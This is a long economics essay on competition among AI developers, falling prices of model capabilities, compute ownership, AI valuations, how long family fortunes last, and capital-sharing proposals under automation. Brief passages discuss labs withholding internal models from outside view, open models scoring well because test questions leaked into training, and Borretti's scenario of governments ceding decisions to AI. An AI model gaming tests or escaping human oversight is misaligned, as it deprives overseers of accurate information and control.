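*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can change models by editing one line of text. Half of the frontier models in the study lost at least half their revenue share within twelve weeks of the launch period. After a year, the typical model had about 4 percent of its early share left. Newer models from rival companies accounted for about four fifths of that loss, and rivals' price cuts accounted for almost none.

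Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's ability to build the next model loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, compared with 96 percent for a single model. A company can therefore stay near the front for years, even though each of its models becomes obsolete within months, as long as it can keep paying for new ones.

Customers on OpenRouter are unusually ready to switch. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably move more slowly. The speed of switching also varies by type of work. A frontier model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but did not fall at all in translation.

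### How quickly a capability becomes cheap

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of 13 each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) bases this estimate on the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, a model that scored 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

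The price of a capability falls fastest at the beginning, by 66 percent every three months, probably because the first company to reach that level can charge extra until others catch up. At that rate, the price drops to about a quarter of the original after four months. A company with a four-month lead therefore has roughly that long to charge extra before it needs something better to sell.

Other researchers find slower declines because they measure something different. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also tracked the cost of reaching a given score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead compared the list prices of all the models on sale, adjusting for capability.

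| Source | What it follows | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given score | 80–90% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Prices on OpenRouter, adjusted for quality | About 70% |
| Zhu | List prices of all models, adjusted for quality | About 40% |

Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, and the data do not show that the price of a completed task has fallen. Part of the decline in prices may also come from investors funding discounts for customers, as one reader of Roodman and Bye suggested. If so, prices could rise when the money runs short.

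People who always want the best model don't save money. The leading model, Fable 5.2, cost $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis' tests, while Opus 5.5, the leader two weeks earlier, cost $10.04. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points lower than Opus 5.5 and cost $1.27 per task, which fits Vipra and Korinek's expectation of fierce competition below the very top.

### How far open-weight models trail

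Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge for older abilities. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, compared with about three months in October 2025. More recent results in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show longer lags of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The British government's AI institute had estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

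These figures cover different skills, so they don't establish that open models are falling further behind. But the general average probably makes open models look better than they are, because developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private material in October, the best open-weight developer's distance from first place grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and its maker, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could download were 26 points behind.

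Many American companies find that good enough. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs consider this a security risk. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to develop American open models.

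Their report warns that companies would need years to remove the Chinese models later, which suggests that some customers find it hard to switch models even when they don't depend on the developer. A ban would also protect the leading American AI companies from some of their cheapest competitors, whatever its effect on security.

### Whether newcomers can still reach the front

Two companies founded in 2023 have built models that ranked at or near the top. xAI's Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. A year later Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, three points behind the leader, and six companies had a model above 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). By October Moonshot had fallen further behind on the index but still led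 one of its nine component tests.

None of those six companies was founded after 2023. This is consistent with the field closing to newcomers, but it is too soon to be sure. xAI took about two years to reach first place, and Moonshot took more than three to come close. A start-up founded in 2024 would have caught up by now at xAI's pace but would need until 2027 at Moonshot's.

Companies that follow the leaders also need far less computing to reach the same level. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released half a year earlier. The two models have nearly the same score on Epoch's index, so Moonshot reached that level with about 1.2% of the computing. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if it is several times too high, Kimi K2.5 still took far less computing.

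Established companies that fall behind can buy their way back. After its Llama 4 model disappointed people, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired that company's chief executive, as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) recounts. Meta's latest model came third in November's Arena vote. So rich latecomers and a few very efficient ones have been able to join the group near the front, but an ordinary start-up would struggle to do so.

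### Who owns the computers

Far fewer companies can build the data centres. Fortune gave these spending plans for 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026):

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 | Position in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion | Large investor in Anthropic |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | Owns Google DeepMind and a stake in Anthropic |
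| Microsoft | About $170 billion | Large shareholder in OpenAI |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | Builds its own models |

The total of about $740 billion compares with about $410 billion in 2025, a figure from Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). By late October, these four companies and Oracle had also committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). That count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

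Owning the most computers has not been enough to build the best model. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft had a model among July's six. Musk's company owns the largest known AI data centre, with computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, but its models still trailed. The labs do depend on the companies that own the computers, however. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can profit from renting out computers whichever lab is ahead.

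The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, though Google's own are an important alternative, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures both. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory these chips need. The International Energy Agency listed memory and chip packaging among the shortages holding back new data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). These shortages favour companies that signed contracts early.

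### Where the profits are

Chip and memory suppliers have earned the clearest profits. In the financial year ending January 2026, Nvidia made about $120 billion in profit on $216 billion of revenue. SK Hynix kept almost half of its 2025 revenue as operating profit.

The companies that buy the chips have gained less so far. The Next Web reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in. They may still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years. But the investment will pay off only if customers rent the computers before they become obsolete.

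Anthropic's margin is hard to judge from outside. At its run rate at the end of July, it would take in about $16 billion a quarter, and computing would use about 60% of that before it paid its staff. Its filing lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year, which is more than its run rate in October.

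Businesses that build products on other companies' models rarely publish their profits, but one sale suggests how much their owners can make. According to Axios, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. That was a very good result for Cursor's shareholders and fits poorly with Neumann's warning about such start-ups, although the buyer builds models itself.

We can't tell from today's profits who will earn the most later. Chip makers' sales depend on labs whose computing bills are growing very fast, and the scarcity that keeps chip prices high may not last.

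### What the valuations assume

In late November, by Parekh's figures, the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and private investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Suppose investors think a mature AI company is worth 25 times its yearly profit. Anthropic would then need to earn $48 billion a year to justify its price. How much revenue that takes depends on how much competition leaves it:

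| Profit per dollar of revenue | Revenue needed | Compared with October's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | $160 billion | 2 times |
| 10 cents | $480 billion | 6 times |
| 5 cents | $960 billion | 12 times |

If Anthropic keeps growing at its recent rate, the first row could be close. The last row describes an industry in which rivals copy every advance within months and customers keep most of the gain. The valuation is therefore partly a bet that the industry will settle enough for the leaders to stop undercutting one another.

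The Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report in late November that such bets now affect the wider financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when a chip maker or cloud company invests in a lab that spends the money on the investor's own chips or computers. If the lab failed, the investor could lose both its investment and a customer. Reuters covered the Bank's report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026).

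The Bank also thought that some share prices still looked stretched after recent falls. Its warning could prove right even if AI succeeds, since container shipping succeeded and most of its investors gained little. For people who hope to escape the underclass through AI shares, a diversified holding reduces the risk of picking the wrong lab but offers little protection if the whole sector falls. A crash might strengthen the leading group, because Alphabet and Microsoft could survive a long shortage of capital more easily than a lab that depends on investors.

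### What lock-in would look like

A company could lead on every test for two years without locking in its position, if its customers would still leave as soon as a rival did better. The best evidence of lock-in would be what customers do after a rival catches up.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Sign of lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter | Halves in 12 weeks | Holds steady after a better rival appears |
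| Price of a capability one year on | Down by about 92% on Epoch's measure | Stays high although others can match it |
| Lag of open-weight models | About 4 to 10 months | Lengthens year after year on the same private tests |
| Newest company to get near the front | Founded in 2023 | Still founded in 2023 several years from now |

The first two would show a fixed ranking of companies, since a company could keep its customers and prices without the best product. The other two are signs of a closed group, whose members might keep changing places for decades. Only the last gives any hint of lock-in so far, and it is too early to be sure.

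All four measures rely on products that people can buy or download. A lab that kept its best model for its own research could pull far ahead while public rankings stayed close, and labs have a reason to withhold a model that can assist their research. Outsiders would have to look for signs such as a growing gap between a lab's internal and released models, which they can see only if the lab gives evaluators access, as Anthropic did with METR.

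## Whether fortunes made now would be kept

Getting rich before work stops paying secures a place at the top only if the money lasts. Very large fortunes have mostly shrunk or changed hands within a few generations, but the descendants of rich families have often stayed slightly better off than other people for much longer.

### How long family wealth has lasted

The longest comparison comes from Florence, where the city's government surveyed the earnings and property of about 10,000 families in 1427. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, matched their surnames to those of about 52,000 people who paid tax in Florence in 2011. They then tested whether people did better in 2011 if those with the same surname had done better in 1427.

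People whose presumed ancestors were at the 90th percentile in 1427 earned only about 5 percent more in 2011, and owned only about 12 percent more property, than people whose presumed ancestors were at the 10th. When Barone and Mocetti shuffled the surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1 percent of the shuffles produced a link as strong as the real one.

A 5 percent advantage is small, but it is surprising that any remains. If each generation kept half of its parents' advantage, only about a millionth would be left after 20 generations. Barone and Mocetti estimate that 4 percent is left, which would require families to keep about 85 percent each generation. The 85 percent figure doesn't describe what ordinary parents pass to their children, though. *Indirect Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility* (2026) explains that surnames are better at revealing persistence over many generations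 than between one generation and the next. People can also share a surname without being related, and the data omit families that left Florence or died out.

Staying at the very top is much harder. Kalsi and Ward (2025), in *The Gilded Age and Beyond*, followed about 85 million Americans from one census to the next between 1850 and 1940. They judged wealth by property value or, in years when the census didn't record that, by whether a household had several live-in servants. Of those in the richest 1 percent, 72 percent had dropped out ten years later. Among people whose grandfathers had been in that group, 93 percent were not in it themselves.

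Mistakes in old censuses make turnover look higher than it was. But servants are easy to count, and 71 percent of households that had several servants in one census no longer did by the next. A rich grandfather still helped a great deal, since about 7 percent of these grandchildren reached the top 1 percent, seven times the share expected by chance. Among those whose grandfathers had been in the top 0.1 percent, 13.5 percent reached the top 1 percent.

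### Why people leave the list of the richest Americans

*Forbes* has published a list of the 400 richest Americans since 1982. The Tax Foundation found that 327 of the people on the 1987 list had dropped off 26 years later. Fewer than a tenth of the people listed in 1982 were still there in 2012. The economist Larry Summers, quoted in Econlib (2014), noted that most of the 1982 group would still have qualified if their wealth had grown by 4 percent a year after inflation. Of the 1,739 people who appeared on the list over 43 years, only 11 were on it every year, according to *Forbes*.

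Some people left the list because they died, and their heirs may each have inherited too little to qualify while remaining extremely rich. Others left because newcomers overtook them. The share of people on the list who were the first in their family to run their business rose from 40 percent in 1982 to 69 percent in 2011.

Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015), in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, use the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans to argue that fortunes generally shrink after they are made. They estimate that inherited wealth typically halves every 20 years or less, relative to economic output per person. They blame spending, charity, taxes, bad investments and division among several heirs. Korom, Lutter and Beckert (2017), in *The enduring importance of family wealth*, studied the same list and found that heirs were more likely to stay on it than self-made entrepreneurs. They credit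 families' control of companies and access to sophisticated financial advice.

Both findings can be true. Korom and colleagues also found that heirs tend to slip gradually down the ranking, while the self-made are more likely either to rise or to drop off altogether. Even the decline that Arnott and colleagues describe is slow for a very large fortune. If a family with 1,000 times the average wealth halved its relative wealth every 20 years, it would take about 200 years to fall to the average, which could be enough for someone hoping to protect their grandchildren from poverty.

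### When families won or lost a fortune by chance

Rich parents also pass on education, contacts and habits, so it is hard to tell how much the money itself helps. An 1832 lottery in Georgia separated wealth from these other advantages by giving away land at random. The state had taken the land from the Cherokee, and nearly every adult white man entered. There were 18,309 parcels of 160 acres for about 85,000 entries.

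In *Shocking Behavior*, Bleakley and Ferrie (2016) traced the families of men who had been eligible. In 1850 the winners were still about $748 richer than the losers, around five years' pay for an unskilled labourer. But Bleakley and Ferrie found that winners' sons grew up no richer and no more literate than losers' sons, and that winners' grandchildren were no more likely than losers' to go to school. The Civil War destroyed a great deal of wealth in Georgia, but it can't explain this result, because the sons already showed no clear advantage in 1860.

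Many winners did not keep the money long enough to pass it on. Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Up from Poverty?*, found that the poorest third of winners were about as poor in 1850 as the poorest third of losers. The gains were mostly among men who ended up in the upper half. Bleakley and Ferrie suspect that people differed in patience, skill at running a farm and taste for reckless risks.

The Civil War provided the opposite test, a sudden loss of wealth. About half of the white South's wealth in 1860 consisted of the people it enslaved, and emancipation wiped that out. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, compared white Southern households that had been equally rich before the war but had enslaved different numbers of people. The larger slaveholders had lost much more by 1870. Yet their sons had almost caught up with the sons of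 comparable households by 1900, and their grandsons had caught up completely by 1940.

In a working paper, Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2019) found more evidence that the recovery came from social ties than from inherited business skill. Skill seemed an unlikely explanation, since the recovery was similar in cities and among both small and large slaveholders. Sons married into other former slaveholding families that had lost less, and such connections helped people invest in new factories or move into office jobs.

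These families had other advantages too. Most kept their land because the government dropped its plans to redistribute it. Southern states also passed laws that restricted where freed workers could go. The families recovered only relative to other white Southerners. Compared with Northerners who had been equally rich, the sons of wealthy Southerners still bore about a quarter of the loss in 1900.

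In Georgia, money alone did little for the next generation. Families in the South lost most of their money but kept their land, status and connections, and their descendants recovered. Money seems to have mattered less than the other things rich families passed on.

### How full automation could change the pattern

Without well-paid work, this would probably reverse, because people could no longer use their skills to rebuild a fortune. They could still gain capital by marrying into a richer family, so good connections might become more valuable.

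AI could also slow some of the losses that have broken up fortunes in the past, though not all of them:

| Why fortunes have shrunk | What full automation might change |
|---|---|
| Heirs overspend | Trusts could limit them, and high returns would make the same lifestyle cost a smaller share |
| Bad investments | AI advisers could prevent many blunders, but not bad luck |
| New founders overtake old families | This would mostly stop, because existing owners would own the new companies too |
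| Several heirs divide the money | This would continue and would matter more |
| Governments tax or seize wealth | This would depend on politics |

Even in an economy without jobs, dividing estates among heirs could greatly change how rich families are relative to each other. Suppose two families are equally rich, and everyone in them marries someone with the same wealth. Couples in one family have two children each, and couples in the other have four. After five generations, each descendant of the larger family would have 1/32 as much as each descendant of the smaller one. If governments cap inequality, Trammell and Patel expect that having many children would no longer leave each child much poorer, so the people who had the most children would eventually make up most of the population.

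If advisers and trusts worked as expected and new founders stopped appearing, wealth would last longer than it ever has. But the first four rows of the table depend on owners keeping their legal rights, and several critics think owners would lose them.

### The argument that no owner would be safe

Borretti imagines the automated economy as a pyramid. AIs and robots at the bottom do all the work, including managing companies, fighting wars and staffing the government. The state at the top enforces the law. Between them is a thin layer of rich people who own the companies but contribute nothing.

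Borretti thinks the state would eventually remove this layer of owners, most likely during a war. It would want to take over factories and aircraft, and the owners would object and sue. But they would have no army, and nobody would depend on their work, so the government could arrest them and transfer their shares while the machines kept running. The rest of the population, already without jobs, would have little reason to defend billionaires.

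One reply to Borretti is that countries which protect property grow richer than countries which seize it. He answers that this is true today because people stop working hard or investing if they expect the state to take the results, whereas an obedient AI would keep working whoever owned it. Another reply is that the rich would control the state and could stop it from turning on them. Borretti doubts that the rich have that much political power, but admits that one essay probably won't persuade anybody who disagrees.

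In the last step of the argument, the officials lose control as well. People need sleep and think slowly, so a government that waits for human approval would be at a disadvantage to one that lets AI decide. Each country would hand over more decisions to avoid losing, until its leaders were only ceremonial. Borretti doesn't think building obedient AI would solve this, because people would still depend completely on machines they couldn't resist.

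Rome offers a precedent for an elite that subdued everyone below it and then disappeared. Rich senators used slave labour to undercut small farmers, and many free citizens fell into debt and became their tenants. Emperors later tied many farm workers to the land. But the senators had come to rely on soldiers for protection, and power gradually passed to military leaders. By the eighth century, the senators were no longer a recognisable ruling class anywhere in the former western empire.

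People who use this precedent expect AI to take the role the soldiers had. They also point to the dictator Sulla, who had many wealthy opponents killed and took their property. If a small group won control of the most powerful AI, the group might see any other rich person as a threat, so a visible fortune could make its owner less safe.

The comparison is better evidence that elites can be replaced than that wealth is useless. Rome's senatorial class lasted for centuries, and some of its descendants became bishops or joined the new aristocracy. Most people who worry about ending up in the underclass would be satisfied with a fortune that kept their family comfortable for a tenth of that time.

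Owners could also lose out without violence. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argues that rapid change would create new kinds of assets, which AIs would understand before people did, so the human share of wealth would shrink towards nothing. Others worry that if AI made every document, recording and video easy to forge, small shareholders might be unable to prove what they owned or notice someone cheating them.

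### What might protect property

Trammell and Ho describe how an arrangement can last even when the people it protects have little power of their own. If one rich person cheats on their taxes today, the other rich people effectively act against that person, because their taxes fund the courts and police. Each of them pays because the same system would punish them if they stopped.

The same logic could protect property. An owner who let the government seize a rival's company without compensation might be next, so owners would have reason to defend one another. Rich countries already respect the rights of many people whose labour employers don't value. Retired people, for example, keep their homes and savings, and governments pay them pensions.

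But pensioners can vote, and the police and soldiers who enforce the law are human. If machines enforced it instead, the vote would guarantee little. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock, or a new bargain among the most powerful owners, could upset such an arrangement.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could still do damage, even if nobody needed their work. One reader replies that the obvious example, a biological weapon, would kill people without harming a data centre, and would give governments a reason to see a large free population as dangerous.

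The end of slavery shows that governments can treat similar owners very differently. Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire under an 1833 law and paid slaveholders £20 million. American slaveholders had been among the most powerful people in their country, but outside the District of Columbia they received nothing, because emancipation came through a war that they lost. According to Ager and colleagues, the prices they paid for enslaved people rose steadily until 1860, with no sign that buyers expected abolition.

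Owners therefore seem safest when change comes through ordinary politics and most at risk when it comes through war, which partly supports Borretti. The example also suggests that investors may get no warning from prices. But Borretti shows only that a government could take everything, not that it probably would. A 50 percent chance that property rights survive would halve the expected benefit of saving for this future, but saving would still help if they did survive.

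### Sharing the capital on purpose

Governments could also change who owns what without abolishing property. Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control each would give people over the capital that produces most income, and not just over the income:

| Proposal | How it works | What it would do to a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Charity by owners | The rich choose to give money away | Prevents poverty only while they want to give |
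| Universal basic income | The state pays everyone cash | Raises the lowest incomes, but ranks change only if people save |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state owns shares and spends or distributes the dividends | Gives the public a lasting share, though private ranks may stay the same |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone receives shares of their own | Narrows gaps in wealth directly |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | People can also shut down the machines they own | Adds bargaining power, much as a strike does |

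They also mention universal basic services, in which the state provides necessities such as food and housing. Like cash, these would prevent poverty without giving people any capital.

Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches may sound cartoonish, and devices that could destroy vital infrastructure would be dangerous. They include the idea to show what full control would mean.

Trammell and Ho give a few reasons for a state to hand out shares instead of cash, even though people could use the cash to buy shares. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Widespread ownership might also protect everyone, including those who don't care about it, from a few owners with too much power. And a large public fund could buy investments that small savers can't.

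Whether people save their payments makes a big difference. Suppose that capital returns 30 percent a year and owners reinvest two thirds of what they have left after tax. The government takes 20 percent of all income from capital and divides it equally. A private fortune then grows by 16 percent a year before its owner's own payment. If everyone also reinvests two thirds of the payment, average wealth grows by 20 percent a year, so every household's distance from the average shrinks:

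distance next year = distance this year × 1.16 ÷ 1.20

The table shows what this does over 20 years to a household with nothing and to a household with 100 times the average.

| What everyone does with the payment | Started with nothing | Started with 100 times the average |
|---|---|---|
| Spends all of it | Still nothing | 100 times |
| Reinvests two thirds | 49% of the average | 51 times |
| Must reinvest all of it | 64% of the average | 37 times |

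In the first row, a basic income leaves the freeze in place. The last row is a form of basic capital in which people receive shares they can't sell, unlike the shares Russians received in the 1990s.

In every row, most households would still keep their place in the ranking, because equal payments narrow gaps without reversing them. But with narrower gaps, differences in saving, risk or family size would more easily move a household up or down.

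### Why capital would be easier to tax fairly but harder to tax at all

Trammell and Patel's main proposed remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital. They expect the case for it to strengthen as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to reward hard work or founding companies by letting people keep most of what they earn. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages.

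Collecting the tax would be harder. To avoid a tax, investors usually let a factory wear out and build the next one abroad rather than move the existing one, which takes time when growth is slow. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. If capital returns 5 percent a year, it takes more than eight years for the low-tax country to have twice as much as the high-tax one. At 30 percent it takes about a year and a half, and at 100 percent about seven months.

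Factories that need no skilled workers could also be built almost anywhere, possibly even at sea or in space. Trammell and Patel expect all this to push down tax rates on capital while countries compete for investment.

Tax havens could also become much more powerful. Most havens have small populations and therefore small economies, so large countries can pressure them. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. In an automated economy, a haven that attracted enough machines might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

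The tax would also do more economic harm than it does now. If growth came mainly from building more machines, anything that discouraged saving would slow growth. Trammell and Patel would accept this harm to limit inequality, but they look for less harmful taxes.

They especially like taxes on large inheritances, combined with payments to people who inherit little. About half of what people leave behind is money they meant to spend but didn't because they died sooner than expected, so taxing it should do less to discourage saving. This combination would also counter the freeze directly, because inheritance would decide most people's starting position. They also like taxes on land and minerals, because owners can't move those assets abroad. But a tax on natural resources can't raise much more than the small share of income those resources bring in.

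They also propose making rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year, which would stop the most patient savers from slowly acquiring everything. But the minimum would have to be far above the 5 percent that American law requires foundations to spend.

All of this works better if countries act together. Trammell and Patel don't expect agreement to be easy, but they have some hope that AI could help by detecting cheating quickly and making threats to punish it more believable.

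### What governments and companies have done so far

Public funds in Norway and Alaska show that shared ownership can work on a large scale. Norway's fund, built from oil revenue, was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant, and helps pay for public services. Alaska's much smaller fund paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. Both funds hold assets that would keep producing income if wages fell.

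The United States has also started a small version of basic capital. A law of July 2025 gives each American child born from 2025 to 2028 a deposit of $1,000, invested in a fund of American companies. The children generally can't withdraw it before they turn 18. American households own roughly $500,000 per person, so the deposit is about a five-hundredth of average wealth. If all investments grew at the same rate, that fraction would be the same when the child grew up, however rich the country had become.

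Plans to tax capital have had less success. In October 2025 the French National Assembly rejected a yearly minimum tax of 2 percent on fortunes above €100 million. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits, wherever they book them. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt multinationals based in the United States from the main parts of the scheme. The exemption covers most of the leading AI companies, which makes the agreement much less useful for sharing the gains from AI.

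AI companies have mostly made proposals. The public wealth fund that OpenAI suggested in April 2026 would belong in the middle of Trammell and Ho's scale, and Musk's "universal high income" is a generous basic income. But when OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation received about 26 percent of the company. The foundation's directors, rather than the public, decide how to use that wealth, so it resembles philanthropy more than basic capital.

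A government that doubts its ability to tax AI companies later could buy shares in them now. Trammell and Ho point out that if a company moves, a tax authority may lose its revenue, but a shareholder still receives dividends. At late November's valuation, a tenth of Anthropic would cost about $120 billion. Norway could afford that by selling about 6 percent of its fund, but would then be betting heavily on one company. A poor country could afford only a far smaller stake.

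## What an early or a late start in AI is worth to a worker

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 is the strongest recent argument for starting early in AI. Few people could buy shares in an AI company before it was famous, but Anthropic's early employees received them as part of their pay. The listing made hundreds of them richer than most company founders.

### What Anthropic's employees gained

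Anthropic paid its staff partly in options and restricted stock units. An option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed price, usually close to the share's value when the company granted the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a free share to an employee who stays long enough. Employees could exercise their options at an average of $2.91 a share, while the public paid $83, about 28.5 times as much.

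Some figures in the news come from Anthropic's filings, and others from models of how the company probably divided the shares. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) is based on the final prospectus. The investment firm Hill produced most of the estimates of individual fortunes, which Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) gives a lower estimate from CNBC for the very richest.

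| Figure | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Average exercise price of options | $2.91 | Filed |
| Employees on 30 September | About 5,300 | Filed |
| Shares that employees can buy with options | 1.77 billion | Filed |
| Shares promised as stock units | 1.03 billion | Filed |
| Average value per employee at $83 | $43.9 million | Calculated from filed figures |
| Employees with more than $10 million | Up to 2,800 | Modelled by Hill |
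| Employees with more than $100 million | About 600, or at least 400 | Modelled by Hill and reported by CNBC |

The average of $43.9 million overstates what a typical employee has. It includes about $85 billion of stock units that employees had not yet stayed long enough to earn, and it does not subtract tax or the $5.2 billion they would have to pay to exercise all the options. A few hundred people also pull it up. If Hill's estimates are right, the median employee has little more than $10 million, about a quarter of the average. Even so, Hill thinks nearly everyone on the staff is now a millionaire.

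The seven founders did far better, each owning about 240 million shares worth roughly $20 billion. At the end of the first day, founders and staff together held about $433 billion. The poorest third of Americans together own less than that, according to an analysis by the financier Steve Rattner cited in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026).

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares, far more than the tenth of Amodei's wealth that Alexander mentioned. If each founder's shares are worth $20 billion, the gifts would total about $112 billion and leave each founder with $4 billion. But the pledges are not legally binding, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

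The founders could give away most of their shares without losing much power over the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters but has no financial value. It is owned by a company that the founders control. An independent trust generally chooses the majority of the board.

### What a new employee would need for the same gain

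For someone who joins now and receives shares at $83, a 28.5-fold rise would mean a share price of about $2,367. The company's total value at that price is harder to work out, because journalists have used different share counts to value the company.

*Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the two main share counts from the final prospectus. The narrow count covers existing shares, while the wide count adds shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, including to employees and to Amazon, which holds notes that convert into shares. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) uses the wide count for its $1.49 trillion valuation.

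| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value after a 28.5-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares | 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion | $31 trillion |
| Existing and possible future shares | 18.1 billion | $1.51 trillion | $43 trillion |

The banks that ran the sale later bought 147 million extra shares, which raises both counts by about 1 percent.

Mixing the counts gives misleading results. Cameron reports that Anthropic's value briefly passed $2 trillion on the first day and ended it at $1.27 trillion, which looks like a fall of more than a third, but the share price fell only about 16 percent, from a high of $115.10 to $97.17. The $2 trillion valuation fits the wide count, while the $1.27 trillion valuation fits the narrow one. Private investors' valuation of $965 billion in May also fits a wide count, so comparing it with $1.10 trillion wrongly suggests that those investors had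 gained 14 percent by the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that they paid $58.90 a share, which makes their actual gain 41 percent.

Even on the narrow count, Anthropic would have to be worth six times as much as Apple, the most valuable company in November at $5.12 trillion. If it were valued at 25 times its yearly profit, it would need to earn at least $1.25 trillion a year, about ten times what Nvidia earned in the year to January 2026. If its share price rose by 30 percent a year, it would take nearly 13 years to reach that value.

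People who expect full automation might reply that $31 trillion will look small in an economy that has grown a hundredfold. They may be right, but the early employees moved up the ranking because their shares rose far faster than almost everyone else's. A new employee whose shares only kept up with the economy would stay at about the same rank.

A new job at Anthropic could still be very good. An employee who receives $1 million in stock units has $1 million once they vest, even if the share price never rises, whereas an option is worthless if the price stays below the exercise price. But the chance to move suddenly from the middle class into the top 0.01% has mostly gone to people who joined earlier.

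### How often such bets pay

That chance may still exist at a company that is not yet well known. Robert Hall and Susan Woodward studied American companies backed by venture capital over about 20 years. They reported in 2010 that founders received an average of $5.8 million when their companies were sold or listed, but almost three quarters received nothing.

A founder can get nothing even when a company sells for a high price, because investors usually have the right to recover their money first. If investors put $50 million into a start-up and it sells for $40 million, they can take the whole price. Employees are in the same position as the founder, but with far fewer shares. On Hall and Woodward's figures, someone with a fiftieth of a founder's holding would get an average of $116,000 from a sale, but most often nothing. Employees who leave before a sale often have only about three months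 to pay for their options or lose them.

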